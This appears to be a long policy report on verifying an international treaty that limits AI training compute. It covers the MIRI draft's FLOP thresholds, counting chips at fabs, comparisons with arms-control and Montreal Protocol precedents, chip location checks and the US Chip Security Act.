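Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better methods will let developers achieve more with 10²⁴ FLOP. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they use FLOP because inspectors can measure it.

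Companies could keep running their existing models. The researchers accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence by much. That judgement is now more than a year old. They write that if a model could automate a large part of AI research, an agreement would have to control how companies run it as well as what they train, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

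### What sixteen chips can do

Under Article V, members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility they have declared to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips but might have to move small clusters to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Members would update their register of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

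Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the cluster achieves 40 percent of its peak speed, together they manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time the largest legal undeclared cluster would need to reach it. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50 percent of peak speed and faster 8-bit arithmetic.

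| Threshold | Time at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% of peak | Time on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 5 years | 2 years |

The exemption for small clusters fits the ban on large training runs quite well, since few people would wait years for a model that would be out of date when finished. It fits the post-training ban less well. In a few months, a group with $500,000 could improve a published model by more than the treaty allows, without owning enough chips to attract an inspection. Scher and colleagues say the exemption might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would double the times in the table, but they chose the limit of 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find.

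Small clusters would be more dangerous working together. A hundred of them, with 1,600 H100s in total, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they could cooperate efficiently. The draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. This arrangement would therefore be illegal, but inspectors would have to detect it.

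### Stricter on machines than on chips

Article VI would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could also cap total annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Scher and colleagues regard a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves impossible, because a ban would give up the benefits of new chips in permitted uses.

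The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce new ones for much longer. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other as long as inspectors tracked the sale. A transfer of equipment, even within one country, would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

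This rule would give the United States and China each a veto over the other's chip industry. The United States could keep EUV machines out of China, as it does now, but China could also block their delivery to American factories. The draft would also ban or supervise research into better chip manufacturing, so China would find it hard to catch up. That might not matter much while neither side could train large models, but it would matter a great deal if the treaty collapsed.

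### Research and institutions

Limits on chips and training become weaker if developers learn to build more capable AI with less computing power. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into training that avoids monitored facilities. It also covers the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The treaty's technical staff would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

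To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. However, they estimate that millions of people have a basic technical knowledge of AI. A few of them might find a much more efficient way to develop AI using ordinary computers, and officials could not detect them by looking for unusual stocks of chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

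An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose new limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Taiwan would have difficulty joining because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

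*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but different institutions. Its council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and decides most questions by majority. A council of two could act faster and would reflect who leads in AI, but other countries would have to obey rules on which they had no vote. These include the Netherlands and South Korea, whose cooperation the treaty needs.

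The council of two also weakens inspections of suspicious undeclared sites. Under the US-China version, both governments would have to approve such an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. A majority of the 15-member council could overrule a reluctant government. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which both drafts take the idea, goes further and lets an inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence services to make up for some of this weakness, but other governments find intelligence reports less convincing than inspectors' reports.

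### Why other drafts allow larger models

Other researchers have proposed much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the figures from four proposals, including the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. The table converts processing speeds into numbers of H100s, counting each chip as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

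| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run: banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Training run: regulated above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Processing speed: banned above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |
| Processing speed: regulated above | 16 H100s | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

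The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than the others. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for their ban. But the earlier paper mentions that number as an example from other people's proposals, in which crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. It also suggests that a panel of experts should revise the limit regularly.

The limits differ by a factor of up to 1,000, mainly because the drafts rely on different safeguards. The MIRI draft would stop the development of more capable general models until researchers know how to make them safe. Miotti and Aguirre would license the development of models across a wide range of sizes and ban only larger ones. Training another model of GPT-4's size would require a licence under their proposals but would be illegal under the MIRI draft. Licensing keeps more of the benefits of AI, but it requires regulators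 to recognise a dangerous training run in advance, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can do.

The drafts also leave different safety margins in case AI methods become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 1,000-fold in a little over six years. A government that expects a treaty to last for decades, or doubts that a ban on research would work, has reason to start with a low limit. But inspectors would then have to watch many more small clusters.

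Limiting a cluster's speed can help enforce a limit on the size of a training run. At 40 percent of peak speed, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would permit would take almost eight years to reach their limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest that Aguirre would permit could reach it in about 290 days, so his proposal depends more on inspectors checking what the chips are doing. Either cluster could complete a run that the MIRI draft bans in under three days.

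There is no good evidence yet for choosing among these numbers. Scher and colleagues call their own thresholds guesses that need further study. A treaty would therefore need a quick way to change its thresholds, and its members would have to trust whoever changed them.

### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent for production limits

Governments have already capped the production of one widely used industrial good, and the cap largely worked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists discovered that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited how much of them each country could produce and consume. It defined consumption as

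consumption = production + imports − exports

The limits covered several gases, so negotiators weighted each one by the damage it does to ozone compared with the gas CFC-11. A chip quota could use H100-equivalents in the same way.

The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs tightened in stages. Members first froze production and consumption at 1986 levels and planned to halve them by the late 1990s. As scientists found worse damage to the ozone layer and the alternatives to CFCs improved, members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. A treaty on chips could also begin with a limit that hardly hurts anyone and tighten it later. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but the delay is riskier for chips than it was for CFCs, because models trained during the early stages would still exist after the limit tightened.

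The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a non-member risked losing customers as well as suppliers. Under a similar rule in the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need authorisation to sell them even ordinary processors made with fairly modern methods. That could cut a country off from the chips in phones and cars, a much harsher penalty than losing access to CFCs.

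Poorer countries also received help. China and India stayed out at first, partly because they did not want to pay for more expensive alternatives just as their people were beginning to buy refrigerators. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs to it. A fund for a chip treaty would have to offer something other than a replacement product, perhaps computing time or free use of permitted models.

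### The illegal CFC-11 and the role of substitutes

In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had been about 13,000 tonnes higher since 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2019 another group used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers that used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

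The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors and relies on what governments report. Scientists could uncover the CFC-11 cheating because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, where a small number of stations can measure the total. But about six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the scientists' report. Hidden chips release nothing that a distant station could detect, so a chip treaty that relied on governments' own reports could miss a violation entirely. A six-year delay would also be far too long, since a forbidden training run might take only weeks.

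The case also shows how existing stocks complicate a limit on production. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 for decades, so scientists had to work out how much of the gas in the air could have come from them before concluding that somebody was making more. Inspectors who found an undeclared AI chip would similarly have to determine whether it was made before the treaty began.

CFCs were easier to give up than AI chips would be, mainly because other substances could do the same jobs. Spray cans could use other gases, and chemical companies developed new coolants for refrigerators. DuPont, the American firm that was the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips and has no harmless substitute to sell. The nearest equivalent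 would be a chip that can run finished models but is of little use for training large ones.

New coolants made it cheaper to comply with the limits on CFCs, so governments could encourage chemists to look for substitutes. But new training methods that need fewer chips would make limits on AI easier to evade, and the MIRI draft would forbid much of the research that might produce such methods.

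## Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors would have to count new AI chips where companies make them, because the chips, unlike CFC-11, leave no trace in the air. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). TSMC made most AI chips of 2025 with a process that probably only two or three plants run, according to the notes to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

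### From blank wafer to registered owner

A fab begins with a known number of blank wafers, called wafer starts. Some break or go wrong during months of processing, and the fab scraps them. While each finished wafer is still whole, the fab tests every die, the rectangle of silicon that will become a processor. The share of dies that work is the yield:

good dies = finished wafers × dies per wafer × yield

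The good dies go to a packaging plant, which joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory and tests the finished chips. Some fail at this stage too, because one bad connection can ruin a whole package. For a full account, inspectors would need the numbers of wafers started and scrapped, dies passed and rejected, memory stacks received, and packages completed and scrapped.

The dies probably carry serial numbers already. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that manufacturers burn an identifier into each die during the wafer test by blowing tiny fuses. The identifier typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. Blowing more fuses could corrupt the number, but changing it to a chosen number would require physically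 rebuilding the circuit. Because the number includes the die's position, inspectors could check that every die on every wafer ended up either in a registered chip or in the scrap.

Cankaya assumes that TSMC has kept these records, though the company has not confirmed it, and wants it to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them. This short code would no longer match the records if anyone later altered an entry, and it reveals neither the serial numbers nor how many chips TSMC made. It would protect accurate records from tampering by a bribed employee or under government pressure, but it could not prove that the records were complete to begin with.

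Belfield's rule that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip could apply from the fab onward. Shavit would apply the same rule to wafers and loose dies, until a register links the finished chip to its owner. Shipping and storage need seals, cameras and signed receipts. Some proposals would locate chips by timing their replies to distant servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that this reveals little until somebody installs the chip.

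Companies have their own reasons to want much of this tracking. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, promotes tracing devices from raw wafer to final product because it improves quality and exposes counterfeits.

### What a 1 percent error can hide

Some invented round numbers illustrate why inspectors could not rely on a single count. If a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 large dies on each and a yield of 80 percent, it makes

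10,000 × 60 × 0.8 = 480,000 good dies a month

If the inspectors' count could be wrong by 1 percent, the fab could hide 4,800 dies a month, or 57,600 a year, by reporting a yield of 79.2 percent instead of 80. The lower figure would look plausible to an outsider, because yields differ from wafer to wafer and usually rise as a fab gains experience with a process.

Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has two dies and eight memory stacks, so the 57,600 dies would make 28,800 chips. The B200, a Blackwell model, has about 2.3 times the H100's total processing performance (TPP), the score used in US export rules. If the hidden chips were B200s, they would equal about 65,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 44 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

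But the fab's owner would also need memory and packaging for the hidden dies. If nothing is lost in packaging, the monthly accounts look like this:

| Item | Monthly total | Hidden by a 1% error | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 480,000 | 4,800 | 2,400 chips |
| Memory stacks | 1,920,000 | 19,200 | 2,400 chips |
| Finished packages | 240,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 chips |

The scarcest hidden part limits the number of complete chips:

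hidden chips = the smallest of (hidden dies ÷ 2, hidden memory stacks ÷ 8, hidden packages)

If inspectors can count memory stacks to within 0.1 percent, the owner could hide only 1,920 stacks a month, enough for 240 chips, no matter how many dies it had taken. After a year it would have 2,880 chips, equivalent to about 6,500 H100s, and the same training run would take more than 14 months on them. That precision seems achievable, because memory stacks are finished products that one company invoices and another receives, but nobody has tried it for this purpose.

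### When the counts are really independent

A second count does little to expose a false one if the same company controls both. TSMC makes and packages most advanced processors, so its packaging figures are a weak check on its wafer figures. The memory count is a better check because it comes from other companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review*, the packaging firm Amkor has signed a ten-year agreement to package and test chips for TSMC in Arizona. This would provide a separate count there.

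Inspectors could also use memory production to check a whole country's processor output. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, quotes an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that implies nearly three wafers of high-bandwidth memory for every wafer of processors in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. A country that made many such processors would need far more memory wafers than processor wafers, and inspectors could look for those memory wafers even if they distrusted the processor fab.

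Hidden stockpiles would undermine this check. The 13 million memory stacks that Chinese companies accumulated in late 2024 would be enough for 1.6 million chips with eight stacks each. Inspectors would therefore have to count both the memory already in warehouses when the agreement began and new production.

They could also make a false yield harder to sustain. The fab in the illustration tests 600,000 dies a month, and 120,000 of them really are defective. If it removes 4,800 good dies and records them as rejects, it will report 124,800 rejects but have only 120,000 to show. An agreement could require the fab to keep its rejects, so that it would have to make up the difference with dummies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for random checks. For a single inspection, it becomes

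checks needed = log(1 − chance of detection) ÷ log(1 − dummies ÷ reported rejects)

For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one dummy, this gives log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 4,800 ÷ 124,800), or about 59 dies. Inspectors could check that many in a morning, provided they can recognise a dummy. The packaging plant should have to keep its failures too. Otherwise it could report good packages as failed ones, and the processor and memory accounts would still balance.

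Baker also describes how inspectors could close other routes to uncounted chips, mostly by adapting methods from nuclear arms control:

| Way to obtain uncounted chips | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Report less output than the machines produce | Instruments on the machines, records of materials purchased, searches at the gates |
| Run undeclared machines in a declared fab | Inspections, comparison of the building with its plans, suppliers' sales records |
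| Remove chips between the factory and the owner | Cameras in transit, random checks of serial numbers on arrival |
| Pretend to destroy scrap or old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the place of destruction |

Baker tentatively considers this system highly reliable. He estimates that chip inspections as a whole would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's nuclear inspections, as a share of the world economy. The estimate assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production. If they had to stop the machines, the costs could be far higher.

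### Guarding the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for searches at factory gates. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from the outside. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gates day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

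Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate. At Votkinsk, the Americans could measure the cargo, X-ray part of a missile inside its canister and have up to eight canisters a year opened. They had no right to enter the factory. In March 1990, during a dispute over the X-ray machine, the plant sent out a few missiles without a scan, but the two governments soon settled the matter. The monitoring ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and neither side had caught the other shipping a banned missile.

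Baker finds that the United States mostly confirmed Soviet and Russian compliance with the INF Treaty until Russia developed a new banned cruise missile. The United States accused Russia of the violation about five years after development began. A different Russian company had designed the missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk's gates could not have seen it.

Chips are much easier to smuggle through a gate than missiles. A standard carrier for 25 wafers is about the size of a small suitcase and, on the numbers above, holds 1,200 good dies, so four carriers would hold the month's 4,800 hidden dies. Gate inspectors at a fab would have to search every parcel, so they would be useful mainly as a backup to the counts inside.

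### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further and opened private factories to international inspectors. Companies that make or use more than a set quantity of certain chemicals declare them to their governments, which report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year. At plants that handle the more sensitive commercial chemicals, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can spend up to four days comparing records with equipment and stocks. At most other plants, they give five days' notice and stay for one day.

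Companies may cover equipment irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors can also set their instruments to identify only chemicals relevant to the convention, which keeps a company's other compounds secret.

These routine visits have made foreign inspectors a normal part of business for many chemical companies, but the visits are not known to have exposed a secret weapons programme. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria used sarin in 2017, more than three years after it joined the convention.

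A member with suspicions of this kind can demand a **challenge inspection** of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but none ever has. Governments may worry that an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear a guilty state, or that the accused would demand one in return. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

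An agreement on chips should therefore not depend on a right that governments are reluctant to use. It could give each side a fixed number of short-notice visits every year, as with the eight canisters at Votkinsk, so that asking for a visit would not be an accusation.

### Trade secrets

Chipmakers keep their yields secret because competitors could use the figures to judge how good a process is, and customers could use them to bargain over prices. TSMC has good reason to be careful. Cankaya notes that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's most advanced process.

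To count chips, inspectors need quantities and serial numbers but not manufacturing recipes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral verifiers and data-sharing methods that protect confidential details. For example, a sealed computer at the plant could compare counts of wafers, rejects and shipments and report only whether they balance, which would keep the company's exact yield secret.

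Protecting secrets is harder if an agreement also requires chips to contain particular security features, because someone then has to check that the design has no hidden way around them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine the designs under tight security and test a few randomly chosen chips. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique protects manufacturing well enough, and would reserve the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

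### Chips with more than one use

The production lines that make AI processors also make phone processors. According to the notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart, because AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

Memory is not a reliable test, however, because half of the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 use ordinary memory. A definition based on speed, like the one in the US export rules, would include these chips, but also some of the fastest gaming graphics cards.

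Inspectors could count every chip above the speed limit at the factory and apply lighter rules to those that individuals buy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random visits to owners of borderline chips to check that they have not combined them into a powerful unregistered cluster. Manufacturers could design chips to fall just outside a definition that is too narrow, whereas one that is slightly too broad would mostly create extra paperwork.

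### Fabs under a party's own control

Comparing counts works best when the companies are in different countries. China's government could press both SMIC and the memory maker CXMT to falsify their records in the same way. The same doubt will apply to the United States as TSMC, Micron and Amkor expand there.

The boundary of a fab can be unclear. SemiAnalysis reported that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC buildings. The buildings work as a single fab, but US regulators treat them as two and have put one on the Entity List. Inspectors who watched only one building could miss wafers that left through the other.

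At such plants, inspectors would have to rely less on company records and more on what they could observe themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses both continuous monitoring and periodic inspections of chip factories. The other party could install instruments on the main machines and keep its own staff on site. It could also compare the fab's reported output with its purchases of foreign materials, for as long as the fab needed them.

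All this would require building a great deal of trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that included American and Chinese researchers, concluded in November that verification methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

If a party will not allow adequate monitoring, its plant can stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking a shutdown with satellite images and measurements of electricity use. A complete shutdown would be fairly easy to confirm but would also stop production of phone and car chips. A partial shutdown would let the plant keep making those, but it would still use power and ship wafers, so outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped making AI chips.

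Koopmanschap and Barten consider a production halt feasible as a last resort because so few plants make processors, memory and packages. Halting only the production of high-bandwidth memory might be a good compromise, since phones and most cars don't use it, although this would not affect Huawei's chips that use ordinary memory. The prospect of a halt would also give plant owners a strong reason to let inspectors in.

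### Could a country build a secret fab?

A secret fab could be small. A line that processed only 500 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each and a poor yield of 40 percent, would make 144,000 good dies a year. If each die were a quarter as fast as an H100, a year's output would be equivalent to 36,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 80 days.

A secret fab would be hard to set up because even a small fab needs nearly the same range of machines, materials and engineers as a large one. It would also need a supply of memory and a packaging line. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today and probably will not be able to for some years. Scher and Thiergart also judge a secret supply chain very difficult to build, but warn that highly capable AI could eventually help someone develop another way of making chips.

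Both judgements depend on how advanced the chips used to train a forbidden model must be. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on fewer or simpler chips, a secret fab becomes more practical. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a secret fab would still be larger and easier to find than the secret data centre it supplied. They therefore expect inspectors to lose track of data centres before fabs.

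Inspectors would probably need help from intelligence agencies to find a secret fab. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. To help find a secret fab, intelligence agencies could look for unusual construction, machines and materials bought through front companies, and engineers who had left their usual employers.

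### Machines already delivered

Chinese fabs have bought many of ASML's older lithography machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and will remain usable for many years. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to accept future verification. Neither that policy nor stricter export rules would affect the machines China already has.

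Inspectors could start with the manufacturers' sales and service records, which show where most of the machines went. They could then visit each machine, attach a seal and monitor how much it is used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also proposes a register of some chipmaking equipment. Complex machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so a machine that disappeared from the register would be harder to keep running, unless its owner had stored parts or found a local supplier.

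Foreign sales records will become less useful as China replaces imported equipment. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that this has already started. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese toolmakers' factories as well as to the fabs. Each year without an agreement will add more machines that don't appear in foreign suppliers' records.

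## Locating chips in use and restricting what they run

Inspectors can use a factory register to find out which chips exist and who first owned them. Once the chips are in use, inspectors also need to know whether they are still where the owner says they are, and what they are computing. These checks work only on declared chips, because inspectors can't locate or monitor chips they don't know about.

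### Visits, cameras and video calls

The simplest way to locate chips is to inspect them in person. Inspectors can check the serial numbers in the racks against the register and leave cameras to monitor the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart point out that this could begin immediately, as long as the host government lets foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Visits also take a lot of staff, so IAPS would reserve them for high-risk exports. A cheaper alternative is a video call in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera, though the operator could still stage the scene or use AI to generate false video. IAPS therefore suggests cheap automatic checks on all chips, followed by a call or a visit if something looks wrong. Visits would cost less per chip under a treaty that gathered chips into a limited number of large sites, as the MIRI draft would.

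### Timing a chip's reply

The most promising automatic check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Modern AI chips can prove their identity by signing messages with a secret key stored inside them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a trusted "landmark server" at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which returns a signed reply. The server measures how long this takes. Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to travel both ways, so

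maximum distance = (round-trip time − signing time) × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, not counting the time taken to sign it, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, assuming the signals travel through fibre. A cautious inspector would allow 1,500 km, because light travels about 50% faster through air.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, next to Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The chip should reply within a few milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight radio link. A limit of 10 milliseconds would easily show that the chip was not in Johor. The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply within roughly a millisecond to prove that it had not crossed the border.

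Indirect cable routes and busy networks delay replies, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. An honest owner may therefore fail the test when the network is busy, but inspectors can repeat it and keep the fastest reply. A distant chip cannot pass by replying late, because delay makes it look even farther away. Each millisecond of error in the estimated signing time also shifts the result by 100 km.

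All this assumes the reply comes from the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart consider the secret key the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A smuggler would probably struggle to do this for thousands of chips, but a government with its own chip laboratories might manage it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different check, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm each other's presence. This shows they are still together but not where they are, so it would not detect if all the machines at a site were moved together.

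IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version of the timing method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method is best suited to supplier and access-for-inspection agreements, which mainly require checking that a chip has not reached a forbidden country. A treaty between the United States and China would require confirming that a chip was still in its declared building. A margin of 100 km could include dozens of other data centres, so this check would have to rely mostly on cameras and chip counts.

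### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

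The bill's Republican sponsor in the House, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a more flexible version in June for the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. Exporters could comply through one of several methods:

- regular audits of the customer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls all the chips
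- timed replies to a landmark server
- any other method that the department finds convincing

The department could demand stricter methods in some regions than in others and keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. Huizenga's text says it does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware. It exempts chips inside the United States, so it could not by itself support a treaty in which both countries limited themselves. It also applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip, which leaves out most chips already installed abroad.

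In July, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate version included the Act by November, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to put the Act in the final defence bill, and that negotiators had changed little. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

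Chipmakers opposed the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman raises the broader concern that customers will avoid tracked chips. He draws on the example of commercial satellites, which he voted in 1998 to put under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Chip customers could eventually make a similar switch, but Huawei currently makes too few chips to give most of them much choice.

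### Nvidia's own software

The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weaker. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could track chips. It also reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found timed replies to be the cheapest option in the bill.

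Nvidia had built such a tool by December 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes optional software that could show which country a chip was in. It uses the chips' "confidential computing" features, which protect data during processing and let the chip prove its identity. Nvidia released the software, Fleet Intelligence, free to customers in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The software also monitors the chips' health.

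On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for some customers outside the United States, namely cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. It will also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about 2 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Nobody has yet published evidence of how well it catches diversion. A smuggler could choose not to run the software, so it will help only if somebody investigates chips that stop reporting.

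### Accounting for the chips' time

A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. To find out, inspectors would test the operators' logs, as Scher and Thiergart propose, until too little time was left unexplained for a forbidden run:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − confirmed chip-hours

A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, the limit on training determines how many of those chip-hours inspectors have to confirm.

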